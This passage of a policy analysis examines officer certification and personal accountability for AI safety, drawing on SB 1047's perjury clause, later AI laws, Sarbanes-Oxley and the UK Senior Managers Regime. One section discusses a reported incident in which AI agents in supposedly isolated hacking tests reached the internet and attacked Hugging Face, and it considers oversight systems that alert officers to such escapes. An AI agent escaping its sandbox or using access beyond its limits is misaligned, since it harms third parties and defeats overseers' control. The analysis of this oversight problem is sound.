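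By 5 June the bill provided for three certificates, all under penalty of perjury. Before training, a developer claiming the exemption had to certify its reasons. After training, it had to test the model and certify whether the exemption applied, with its methods and results, no later than 30 days after release. Developers without an exemption had to certify compliance every year and describe the model's hazardous capabilities and the risk that the safety protocol would not be enough. The bill specified the signer's rank only for the annual certificate.

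The California Legislature's June draft also lowered the standard, requiring developers to "provide reasonable assurance" that a model was not hazardous, which "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". A developer that claimed the exemption by mistake and in good faith would still have complied with that part of the bill if it reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it met the other duties. Amendments proposed in the Assembly then removed the exemption, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*. Without it, no developer would have to certify before training that its model was harmless.

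### What perjury requires

In California, perjury covers false written certificates as well as lies in court. Under *Penal Code section 118*, someone who certifies under penalty of perjury commits the crime by wilfully stating as true "any material matter which he or she knows to be false". The punishment is two, three or four years in prison under *Section 126* of the same code (2024).

The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 2640. Perjury (Pen. Code, § 118)* (2025) contains the instructions that judges give to juries. If prosecutors charged a chief technology officer over a safety certificate, they would have to prove that:

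1. she certified the statement under penalty of perjury, in circumstances where the law permits such a certificate;
2. she wilfully stated that the information was true although she knew it was false;
3. the information was material, which in court proceedings means that it would probably influence the outcome (for other documents the judge has to supply a suitable definition);
4. she knew that she was signing under penalty of perjury;
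5. she intended to certify falsely;
6. she signed the certificate and delivered it to someone, intending people to take it as true.

An executive who actually believed the statement she certified is not guilty of perjury, even if she was mistaken. If she later corrected the certificate, the jury may treat that as a sign that she never meant to lie. Prosecutors don't have to prove that she knew the information was material, but they can't rely on one witness alone to prove that the statement was false, and the jurors must all agree on which statement was false.

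Under the bill, an officer who signed a mistaken safety certificate but believed it was true would not have committed perjury. For example, a company might test whether its model can help someone make a dangerous pathogen, find that it can't, and certify the result, only for an outside researcher to get the model to help a month later. A letter organised by Y Combinator, a company that funds and advises start-ups, was therefore wrong to claim that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software" (quoted in Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was closer to the truth in *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha*, which warned that "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" to the new agency could mean jail. That is correct if misrepresenting means lying, but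 not if it includes honest mistakes.

The critics could have made more of another rule in the jury instructions. The law treats an unqualified statement that someone doesn't know to be true as one she knows to be false. An officer who signed "this model has no hazardous capability" without knowing whether it was true could commit perjury, even if the statement turned out to be right. She can protect herself by certifying only what she knows, such as which tests the company ran, what they found and what they left out.

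### Where the critics had a point

The rule about unqualified statements matters more when the science is uncertain. Chris Lengerich, the founder of Context Fund, told Bloomberg Law that developers could not say before training whether a model would have hazardous capabilities (Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*). He was probably right for a model much larger than any before it. Under the June draft, a developer could avoid this problem by not claiming the exemption, but it then had to sign the annual certificate covering duties that nobody had yet defined precisely, such as not training a model while an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. An officer who certified compliance was giving an opinion on a question that experts disputed.

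This vagueness worried honest officers, but it would also have made dishonest ones unlikely to be convicted. A prosecutor would have had to show that the officer knew the risk was unreasonable, and the officer could almost always have found an expert who had thought otherwise.

A coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that developers would have to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models (R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*). Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists claims like this among the main distortions of the debate, because the bill required reasonable assurance and expressly did not require certainty. That defence works for the June text but is weaker for the spring drafts, under which a developer that wanted the exemption had to rule out even the possibility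 that a model might come close to being hazardous. The critics exaggerated, but the original standard required more certainty than anyone could have.

Some critics also feared an ambitious prosecutor. Only the attorney general could have enforced the bill's civil penalties, but elected district attorneys in California's 58 counties bring most of the state's criminal cases. One of them could damage a company by opening an investigation, even without winning a conviction. Polinsky and Shavell worry that managers will take excessive precautions if courts sometimes punish careful people, and that concern applies here too. Wiener replied that "good faith mistakes are not perjury", and neither are wrong predictions about a model. Brookings adds that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win even less often, because intent is hard to prove. That should reassure honest officers, but it should also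 weaken the law's power to deter dishonest ones.

The objection that the bill would burden small developers was mostly a misunderstanding by June, when the bill covered only models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100m. The objection was stronger in April, when the draft had no cost threshold and included any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, so it would have covered smaller companies as computing got cheaper.

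Small companies could still have suffered indirectly. A letter to Wiener published by the House Science Committee Democrats argued that developers would stop releasing open models, which smaller firms depend on, if they were liable for what others did with them. The certificate would have made developers even more reluctant to release open models. In the June draft, it covered a duty to take reasonable measures to stop anyone from turning the model into a version that causes critical harm. An officer whose company had published its model's weights would have struggled to sign it, because anyone with the weights can train the safeguards away.

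### Perjury goes, and then the bill

Wiener announced a large set of amendments on 15 August 2024. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, summarises them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. They removed the penalty of perjury, so that the bill created "no new criminal liability". Certificates became "statements of compliance", which developers would send to the attorney general because the amended bill no longer included the Frontier Model Division. "Reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care", the ordinary test in negligence cases. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reports that the amendments followed objections from industry, including Anthropic, and left only civil penalties for false statements to the authorities.

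Under the California Legislature's final text, the chief technology officer or someone more senior still had to sign every year, and also within 30 days of a model's first release. The new statement was more demanding than the old certificate in that the signatory had to describe how she had checked that the company complied, including what she had read, what tests supported the statement, and how to contact any outsiders she had relied on. An officer who signed without checking would have had to admit it or describe a check that never took place.

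In August, the sanction changed more than the statement did. Before then, an officer would have committed perjury as soon as they delivered a false certificate. Afterward, the bill's civil penalties applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage, theft or an imminent threat to public safety. The company, rather than the officer, would pay up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. Brookings thinks the loss of the perjury clause might not matter much because convictions are so rare. It regards the limit on suing before harm occurs, which Anthropic had requested, as a much bigger loss.

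The Senate passed the bill 29–9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. His main objection, which had little to do with the officer's signature, was that the bill chose models by their size and cost, so it would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous in sensitive uses.

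### What the later laws kept

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes it as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Developers must publish a report when they release a frontier model. Those with annual revenue above $500m must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1bn in damage.

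SB 53 doesn't require any officer to certify a developer's safety claims, but it bans developers from making a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its own framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

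An officer who honestly but carelessly believes a false statement does not commit perjury, but a company that publishes the statement may break SB 53, because its belief has to be reasonable as well as honest. The penalty is much weaker than for perjury, however. The company pays it, and the legislature cut the maximum from $10m to $1m shortly before passing the bill. The executive in the worked example would bear only $20,000 of a $1m fine through his shares.

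New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. It too lets the state attorney general seek civil penalties against developers that make false statements, up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. The version legislators passed in June allowed up to $10m and $30m.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Representative Jay Obernolte drafted in July, has a similar rule in section 4(e). In the report it publishes when releasing a model, a developer may not "knowingly make an inaccurate statement" or knowingly convey a false impression about anything the report must cover. The bill exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but this adds little because the rule already applies only to knowing violations. The fine can reach $1m for every day that a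 violation continues, so a false report left online for 100 days could cost the company $100m, of which the executive in the example would bear $2m.

| Text | Who makes the statement | When a false statement breaks the rule | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | An officer, every year | The signatory knows it is false | Two to four years in prison for the signatory |
| SB 1047, final text | An officer, every year and at release | Mostly left to existing law on false documents | Fines on the company if a violation causes harm or an imminent threat |
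| SB 53 | The company | It is materially false or misleading, unless made reasonably and in good faith | Up to $1m, paid by the company |
| FRONTIER Act, section 4(e) | The company, at release | The company knows it is inaccurate or misleading | Up to $1m a day, paid by the company |

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verification organisation, whose lead partner would certify that its report is accurate and leaves out nothing important. Section 4 does not require any of the developer's own officers to sign, although the bill has criminal penalties elsewhere. The outside partner may be more honest than an executive with billions at stake, but cannot order a delay and sees only what the company provides. The report must describe any limits on the partner's access.

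### What happened when executives signed for the accounts

The United States has required chief executives of listed companies to certify their accounts since 2002, when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The chief executive and the chief financial officer each sign two certifications with every quarterly and annual report.

The certificate under section 302 carries civil penalties. The officer states that he has reviewed the report, that to his knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. He also certifies that he has set up controls so that important information reaches him, recently evaluated them, and told the auditors about any serious weakness. These extra statements make it harder to plead ignorance, because an officer whose staff never told him about a fraud may still have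 lied about having a system to detect it.

Section 906 adds a certification, backed by criminal penalties, that the report meets the legal requirements and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't can be fined up to $1m and imprisoned for up to ten years. If the officer does so wilfully, the limits are $5m and twenty years, five times the longest prison term for perjury in California.

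Richard Scrushy was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Act. His company, HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals, had overstated its earnings by about $2.7bn. Fifteen former employees pleaded guilty, including five former chief financial officers, and several of them testified that Scrushy had directed the fraud. He argued that they had carried it out without his knowledge and were blaming him to get shorter sentences. In June 2005 an Alabama jury acquitted him on all 36 counts. Four years later, in a civil suit by shareholders, a judge found him responsible and ordered him to pay about $2.9bn, far more than he had.

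Scrushy's case was much easier to prosecute than a case over an AI safety certificate would be. HealthSouth's accounts were plainly false, and senior executives testified that he knew. In an AI case, prosecutors would first have to prove that the model was more dangerous than the executive had certified. Weston Smith, a former HealthSouth chief financial officer, did plead guilty to charges that included false certification under the Act, and he received 27 months in prison. Prosecutors have rarely used section 906 since. When they can prove that an executive knowingly signed false accounts, they can usually also prove ordinary fraud.

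The certificates changed how companies pass information to the top. The chief executive of a group with 200 subsidiaries can't check their accounts himself, so many companies ask the head of each division to sign an internal certificate, and division heads ask the same of their own managers. If the accounts turn out to be false, these sub-certificates give the chief executive evidence that he asked the right questions. But if a divisional manager writes that the stock figures are wrong and the chief executive signs anyway, prosecutors have a document showing that he knew.

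It is harder to establish whether these certifications made accounts more truthful. In June 2002, a month before the Act, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the top two officers of nearly 1,000 large companies to swear to their accounts. Chang, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2006), in *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers*, found that the share prices of companies that complied rose more than expected. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) studied the same order in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* and found no reaction distinguishable from ordinary price movements. Both studies measure what investors learned from the signatures, so neither shows whether the signatures prevented fraud.

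*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) examines companies' accounts and distinguishes two ways to reach a profit target. Suppose a company is $10m short. It could decide that customers will eventually pay $10m more of their unpaid bills, which raises reported profit without bringing in any money. This is called accrual-based earnings management, because accruals are the part of profit that has not yet arrived as cash. Or the company could put off $10m of research or maintenance until January, which is called real earnings management. The accounts are then accurate, so the officers can certify them honestly, but the company may be worse off.

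Cohen, Dey and Lys could not observe accounting manipulation directly, so they estimated each company's expected accruals from its sales growth, equipment and the pattern in its industry that year. They treated the unexplained remainder as a sign of manipulation. To detect real earnings management, they looked for unusually low operating cash flow, unusually high production costs and unusually low spending on research, advertising and administration. High production costs are a warning sign because a factory that makes more than it can sell spreads its fixed costs over more units, which makes each unit sold look more profitable.

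Between 1987 and 2002, accrual-based manipulation rose while real manipulation fell. After the Act, both trends reversed through 2005, when the data end. The same switch occurred at companies that only just met their profit targets, which are the most likely to have manipulated their earnings. The results suggest that managers kept trying to reach their targets but switched to methods that certification could not expose.

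The evidence can't show that certificates caused the change. Sarbanes-Oxley also created a new regulator for auditors and strengthened audit committees, and it applied to all listed companies at about the same time, leaving no obvious comparison group. Enron's collapse had also frightened executives and auditors before the Act passed. Some unexplained accruals reflect honest business decisions that the model fails to predict. But managers' accounts suggest that they do make real sacrifices to reach targets. For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives. About 80% said they would cut spending on items such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target, and 55% would delay a new project even if that somewhat reduced the company's value.

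The evidence about costs is better. Section 404 of the Act requires an assessment of the financial controls that the officers certify, and companies with less than $75m of publicly held shares did not have to comply at first. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared companies just above and just below that line. Those that had to comply reported profits more cautiously, but they paid much higher audit fees and lost market value. This supports SB 1047's decision to exempt models that cost less than $100m to train, since a company that can afford to train a more expensive model can also afford an audit.

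An AI certificate could produce a similar switch. If an officer certifies the results of twelve specified tests, the company has a reason to do those tests well and to fund them by cutting open-ended work, such as looking for dangers that nobody has thought to test for. The officer could then sign truthfully while the company's safety work got worse.

### A signature on the Hugging Face tests

Suppose the June 2024 draft had become law and an OpenAI officer had signed an annual certificate on 30 June 2026, eleven days before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Whether she committed perjury would depend on exactly what she had certified.

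If she had certified that OpenAI's models would not attack anyone's computers, her prediction would have proved false within two weeks, but she would not be guilty if she had believed it. If she had certified that the hacking tests had no internet access, the statement would already have been false, because an internal team had seen agents reach the internet in late May. She would be guilty only if she had known it was false, and the published accounts do not show that any senior officer knew.

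She might still be guilty under the rule about unqualified statements. If she had certified that the tests were isolated without asking anyone who ran them, a prosecutor could argue that she had stated as fact something she did not know to be true. Her best defence would be that she believed the engineers' original design had worked. Jurors might accept that, since most people at the company seem to have believed it.

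A statement modelled on section 302 would have been more useful. Suppose she had to certify that she had a system to alert her when agents escaped their limits, and that she had checked within the past 90 days that it worked. If there was no such system, she would know it, and would have to refuse to sign, build one or lie. If the system existed but failed, she would have signed truthfully, but she might have heard about the problem in time for the next certificate. On the public facts, the clearest chance of a knowingly false statement from a senior officer is in what she said about her own checks.

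Sub-certificates could have helped too. Before signing, she would probably have asked the heads of the testing and security teams to certify their parts. Someone would then have had to put the May observations in writing or sign a document that left them out. The on-call staff who advised on 27 June that the run could continue might have been more careful if they had expected to certify that advice. But they might equally have ended up taking the blame.

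These statements would be useful only if the law required them, and the later texts do not fully cover the Hugging Face tests. SB 1047's final version required an annual statement only for models in commercial or public use, so a company would not have had to submit one for an unreleased model it was still testing. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act would cover any loss of control of a frontier model and require a report within 72 hours. But section 4(e) applies only to the report published on release, so a lie in the incident report would fall under the general federal law against false statements to the government, which carries up to five years in prison.

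An outcome certificate states what the model is or will do, such as that it won't cause a catastrophe. A process certificate states what the company did, such as that it finished the planned tests. The public mostly cares about outcomes, but perjury law works much better for statements about process.

The release in the worked example carries a 2% chance of catastrophe. If the executive certified that no catastrophe would happen, he would be right 98 times in 100, and in the other two cases he could truthfully say he had thought the statement very likely to be correct. If he instead certified that the company had completed the extra months of safety work when it had skipped that work, the statement would be false on the day he signed it. An auditor could establish that from the dates, whether or not anyone came to harm. But if the planned tests were too weak to detect the danger, the executive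 could complete them, truthfully certify that they were done, and release a model just as dangerous as before.

Lawmakers could also require the company to certify its own estimate of the danger and the evidence for it. SB 1047's final version came close, since the signed statement had to assess the risk that the safety protocol would not prevent critical harm. If an executive's safety team had told him that the chance of catastrophe was 2%, he would be lying if he certified 0.1%, unless he had honest reasons to disagree. The team's emails would be the main evidence against him. A trial would avoid much of the argument about uncertain science, because the jury would have to decide whether he had reported what he believed, not what the true risk was.

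An honest risk estimate protects the public only if an estimate that is too high has consequences. SB 1047 prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the immediate release in the worked example would very probably have posed one. An executive who certified the 2% risk would be admitting that he could not lawfully release the model, and under the perjury drafts he would risk prison if he wrote 0.1% instead. SB 53 contains no such prohibition, so he could publish the 2% estimate, explain how the company arrived at it, and release the model the same day, as long as the company's own framework allowed it.

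Even with the prohibition, the perjury clause would probably have been enforced too rarely to deter false certificates. If only one false certificate in fifty led to prison, the sentence would deter the executive only if he considered it worse than losing $5bn, and prosecutors charge perjury so rarely that the actual rate may be lower. He could also avoid perjury by never asking his staff for an estimate, since he would then have no figure to misstate.

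## Naming a responsible manager: the UK regime

An executive who never asks staff about a danger is hard to convict of lying about it. British banking rules address this problem by making it part of a senior manager's job to ask. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016, each senior manager has a written list of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in one manager's area, regulators can fine that manager or ban them from the industry for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it, even if they didn't know it was happening.

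### After the banking crisis

The British government rescued several large banks in 2008, but hardly any of the people who had run them were penalised. The regulator at the time, the Financial Services Authority, fined one senior HBOS executive, Peter Cummings, £500,000 in 2012 but never fined the bank's chief executives.

That summer Parliament appointed a commission on banking, after traders at several banks had manipulated LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. The *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, repeats the commission's main complaint that senior bankers had escaped blame by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". If a dozen executives vote to sell a bad product, each can point to the vote and to the subordinates who were supposed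 to check the product. According to Mondaq's *Personal responsibility of directors and senior managers of banks*, the commission thought this had led the regulator to put cases against senior people in the "too difficult" box.

In *Changing banking for good* (2013), the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards recommended assigning each key responsibility to one person, who would remain responsible even if they delegated the work or a committee made the decision.

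### Approval, statements and maps

Two regulators run the resulting system. The PRA oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how financial firms treat customers and markets.

A bank can't appoint a chief executive, a finance chief or the chair of its board until the regulators have approved the person as fit and proper. The bank must first check the candidate and send the regulators a statement of responsibilities, which lists what the candidate will be in charge of. The regulators also require every bank to assign certain responsibilities, such as whistleblowing and the use of outside contractors. A responsibilities map puts all the managers' duties in one document, so that a supervisor can see who runs what and whether any duty is unassigned.

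Under the Certification Regime, the bank itself must certify each year that less senior staff who could do serious damage are fit for their jobs. Nearly all staff must also follow conduct rules, and extra rules require senior managers to take reasonable steps to control their part of the business, make sure it follows the regulators' rules, and oversee the people they delegate to.

Since 2016 senior managers have also had a statutory duty of responsibility. To punish a manager for breaching it, the regulator must show that:

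1. she was a senior manager of the firm;
2. the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
3. at the time, she was responsible for managing the activity in which it did so;
4. she did not take the steps that someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach.

Suppose a bank's software for spotting suspicious payments stops working and nobody notices for six months. The manager responsible for preventing financial crime isn't liable merely because she holds the job. But if any competent person in that job would have asked for monthly figures and seen that they had dropped to zero, she can't defend herself by saying nobody told her. The test resembles negligence, except that a regulator enforces it and no victim has to prove a loss. The usual penalties are fines, public censure and bans.

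### The burden of proof

The commission wanted a tougher version, in which the regulator had to prove only the first three points and the manager was then guilty unless she could show she had taken reasonable steps.

Parliament enacted this reversal in 2013, and banks began preparing for it. On 15 October 2015, less than five months before the regime was due to start, the Treasury announced that it was dropping the reversal (Venkata, *A change of heart*, 2016). The government and both regulators had previously supported it. CMS's *Investigations and enforcement column* (2015) describes the reversal as the most controversial part of the regime, one that many people found hard to reconcile with English legal principles.

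A peer who supported the change told the House of Lords that many senior managers might have refused postings to London, since they could run a global business just as easily from New York. In Parallel Parliament's *Bank of England and Financial Services Bill [HL] Debate* (2015), Lord McFall disagreed, arguing that the new test would leave the standard for proving guilt unchanged and that the old approach had "failed time and again".

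The burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing. If a manager claims that she asked about a faulty system over lunch, and the engineer doesn't remember, she would have lost under the commission's version but may well win under the present one. This would matter at an AI company where people settle many things in quick calls. Reversing the burden would also have given managers a stronger reason to keep notes, though the notes might not have made anyone safer.

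### A crime for wrecking a bank

The regime itself carries no prison sentences. For the worst cases, the commission wanted a criminal offence of reckless misconduct in the management of a bank, and ministers agreed in the *Government response to the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards*. CMS's *The Banking Standards Report* noted that the offence would apply only to the senior people covered by the new regime.

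Section 36 of the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013 made it a crime for a senior manager to cause a bank to fail. The offence covers a manager who takes or agrees to a decision about how the bank does business, or who fails to take steps she could have taken to stop it. The decision must have caused the failure, she must have known of the risk that it would, and her conduct must have fallen far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in her job. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison.

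Nobody appears to have been charged since the offence came into force in March 2016. Very few British banks have failed since then, so there have been few opportunities to prosecute. The best-known failure, Silicon Valley Bank UK in 2023, followed the collapse of its American parent. The offence applies only if a bank fails, so a banker whose reckless gamble succeeds has not committed it. Prosecutors would also have to link the failure to a particular decision, perhaps one that a committee made years earlier.

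An equivalent for AI would have similar weaknesses. The executive in the worked example knows that his release carries a 2% chance of catastrophe, so he might well satisfy the knowledge requirement. But he would face no charge in the 98% of cases where no catastrophe occurs.

### Jes Staley's two cases

The best-known person punished under the regime is Jes Staley, chief executive of Barclays from 2015 to 2021. In 2016 he tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising someone the bank had hired. The FCA and PRA fined him £642,430 in 2018 for how he responded to the whistleblower.

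His second case concerned Jeffrey Epstein, the sex offender. Staley approved a letter in which Barclays told the FCA that the two men did not have a close relationship. In emails, Staley had called Epstein one of his "most cherished" friends. The letter also claimed that they had lost contact well before Staley joined the bank, but they had been in touch in the days before Barclays announced his appointment.

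The FCA banned Jes Staley from senior jobs in finance and proposed a fine of £1.8m. In June 2025 the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals against the regulator, agreed that he had acted recklessly and upheld the ban. The tribunal cut the fine to £1.1m because Barclays had meanwhile refused him deferred shares he might have received (FCA, *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban*, 2025).

The cases against Staley were about hunting for a critic and misleading a regulator about Epstein, not whether he ran a safe bank. Emails largely proved the Epstein case. The FCA also acted against Carlos Fuenmayor, a senior manager at BancTrust, for failing to disclose information. Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* describes a trend toward such cases. Existing law on false statements could already cover much of this conduct. An AI regime would add more if it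 could also punish a manager who honestly but carelessly let something dangerous go ahead.

### The chief information officer of TSB

That happened to Carlos Abarca, who was in charge of technology at TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers. The account below comes mostly from the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023).

TSB ran on the computers of its former owner, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell bid for it in 2015, TSB decided to move to a new system that Sabadell's IT subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run. Abarca had been chief executive of SABIS in Spain. His statement of responsibilities put him in charge of designing and managing the move, and he was also responsible for TSB's relationship with SABIS.

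TSB planned to switch in November 2017 but postponed, and Abarca was instrumental in the delay. The new schedule slipped as well, and TSB departed from some of its testing plans to keep to it. On 5 April 2018 SABIS wrote that it felt comfortable the system would be ready, although some tests were unfinished. It passed on its suppliers' assurances, most of which had caveats.

Abarca didn't ask for an updated letter before the final decision, or check whether SABIS had questioned what its suppliers told it. On 17 April he gave the board a statement that SABIS was ready, adding, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board's papers did not include the letter.

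TSB switched over the following weekend. The data arrived intact, but online banking, telephone banking, mobile banking and branch technology all failed to some extent. The problems affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fully resolve them until December.

The PRA fined TSB £18.9m in December 2022 and Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 in April 2023. It set Abarca's fine at 15% of his annual pay of about £777,000, then reduced it by 30% because he settled. Doyle Clayton's *PRA fines the former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank* (2023) calls the case against him the first action for a breach of the senior managers' conduct rules.

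The PRA fined Abarca because he relied on a supplier's hopes without checking them, and did not reassess the supplier, SABIS, after earlier, smaller launches went wrong. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless, so a perjury charge over his statement to the board would almost certainly have failed. An AI executive could make the same mistake by telling the board that a model is safe without checking the testing team's claims.

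The case also shows that the sanction can be weak. Abarca's fine was about 10% of one year's pay and came five years after the failure. Because he settled, no tribunal decided how much checking would have been reasonable. The PRA began investigating him because the migration had failed, although the rule he broke concerns his conduct and he would have broken it even if the migration had succeeded. Regulators are much more likely to look for such breaches after something has gone wrong.

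### How often regulators act

Cases like Abarca's are rare. Sheen reports in *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years* that the FCA opened 34 investigations in that period and completed one successful action. The PRA had opened investigations into 26 individuals by late 2020, but most of the cases it had brought by then concerned breaches of older rules.

By April 2022 the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers, according to Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*. The law firm Ashurst counted 45 new FCA cases against individuals between November 2024 and July 2025. Only seven were against senior managers, three of them chief executives.

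More recent totals are harder to interpret. The FCA opened 23 enforcement operations between June and December 2025, and FIN's *FCA publishes inaugural Enforcement Watch* (2026) reports that six of them targeted individuals only. AML Intelligence puts such cases at fewer than 1% of new matters, which seems inconsistent with six out of 23. Many of the individuals the FCA investigates are not senior managers, because its work includes insider dealing and people who run financial businesses without permission. Of the 36 operations the FCA closed in 2025/26, 16 ended without action, according to Linklaters' *FCA releases latest stats on enforcement* (2026).

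A low number of fines could result from managers taking more care or from regulators missing most breaches, so it doesn't show whether the regime has failed.

### Whether managers behave better

For its 2020 evaluation of the regime, the PRA studied its own records, interviewed practitioners and advisers, and surveyed its supervisors, 140 regulated firms and some of their senior managers. Of those who replied, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry.

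The regulator was asking people whose careers it controls whether its own policy had made them behave better, so few were likely to say no. The PRA admitted that such a survey should be treated with caution. Reid adds in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample covered less than 10% of regulated firms. The survey measured opinions about behaviour across the industry, which do not show that banks took fewer dangerous risks.

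Independent evidence is more modest. In the Banking Standards Board's annual survey, the share of bank employees who agreed that their senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. But the group of employees surveyed changed over that period, and other reforms after the crisis may explain some of the rise. The PRA also looked at bonuses and found that firms reported nearly 400 serious incidents between 2014 and 2018 that led them to cut somebody's pay, but the data did not show that the regime had made such cuts larger or more frequent.

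Ordinary supervision provides better evidence that the regime is useful. About 70% of PRA supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account. When they write to a bank about a risk, they increasingly ask it to name the manager who will deal with the risk. They can do this every month without proving that anyone has broken a rule. Sam Woods, who ran the PRA at the time, said in 2018 that the PRA would ask which manager was "on the hook" for each of its priorities.

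The effect of the approval process is harder to judge. In the year to September 2020 the PRA received 1,360 applications and approved 1,146, while firms withdrew 98. It interviewed about 5% of candidates and had never formally rejected an applicant. Some firms probably withdrew candidates who were about to fail, so the process may keep out more people than the formal record suggests.

### Making the regime lighter

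Ministers now want to halve the regime's administrative burden. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) concludes from a decade's experience that several of the regime's legal requirements add work without improving how firms are run. Most of the 58 responses to its consultation favoured removing the Certification Regime from statute, and several called the annual certificate a formality. Much of this evidence comes from firms that would save money from the changes, so it has the same weakness as the PRA's survey.

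The regulators simplified some of their rules between April and July 2026 and proposed bigger changes in October. Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) reports that the October proposals would abolish the Certification Regime. The whole system, including senior managers, covers about 139,000 people. The FCA estimates that the proposals would cut firms' annual costs of £434.5m by about 53%. For some senior roles, such as the chairs of certain board committees, a firm would only have to notify the regulators of an appointment. Lawyers warn that this could let in "bad apples", according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*.

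The duty of responsibility would stay, even for managers whose appointments the regulators no longer approve. But the FCA would abolish the role Abarca held, a catch-all for senior people in charge of an area that no other role covers. A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026) explains that firms would have to move these responsibilities to other senior managers, who could rely more on delegation and layers of management to show that they were in control. Someone in Abarca's job might therefore work for the named manager, who would be more senior but know less about the computers.

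The main changes depend on a bill that reached the House of Commons in September 2026, and Travers Smith expects the new rules in the second half of 2027 (*FCA SMCR Review*, 2026).

### AI inside banks

The regime already applies when a bank uses AI. According to *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability* (Noon, 2026), regulators asked whether to create a separate responsibility for AI, and most of the feedback opposed it. The regulators decided that the manager responsible for a business area is also responsible for the AI used in it. The manager responsible for lending decisions is therefore responsible for a model that makes them, even if nobody has told her so.

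This arrangement avoids leaving AI to a technical specialist with no power over the business. But it is hard to decide what steps are reasonable for a manager who can't see how the system reaches its decisions. The FCA's Mills Review, published in July 2026, found that when a system acts by itself and people only monitor it, a manager may struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reports that no respondent to the review wanted to change who is accountable. The review recommended more guidance on reasonable steps.

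The regime does not cover the company that made the model. If a bank's AI system fails badly, the bank's lending manager may have to explain to bank regulators, as Abarca did, why she trusted the supplier, but the supplier's executives have no such duty.

### Prison for technology managers

The Online Safety Act 2023 applies to managers of technology companies. It covers social media, search engines and other services that carry content from their users, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it. As passed, it covers only some AI chatbots.

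Ofcom can demand information from a company and require it to name a senior manager who will make sure that it answers. If the company commits an offence, such as giving Ofcom false information, a named manager who failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it is also guilty. A convicted manager can be sentenced to up to two years in prison.

Ministers added another offence after Conservative MPs threatened to rebel in January 2023. When Ofcom finds that a company has broken certain duties to protect children, it can order the company to take specific steps. A company that disobeys the order without a reasonable excuse commits a crime, and a senior officer is also guilty if she consented to the offence or it resulted from her neglect. The maximum sentence is again two years in prison.

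The order removes most of the doubt about what the manager had to do. Managers cannot be imprisoned for misjudging what child safety required in general, because the crime begins only after Ofcom has specified what the company must do. The weakness is that a company can do a great deal of harm before it receives an order.

Such offences are also hard to enforce abroad. Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for ignoring its requests for information, but 4chan's lawyer had already said that the site would not pay.

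### What an AI version would need

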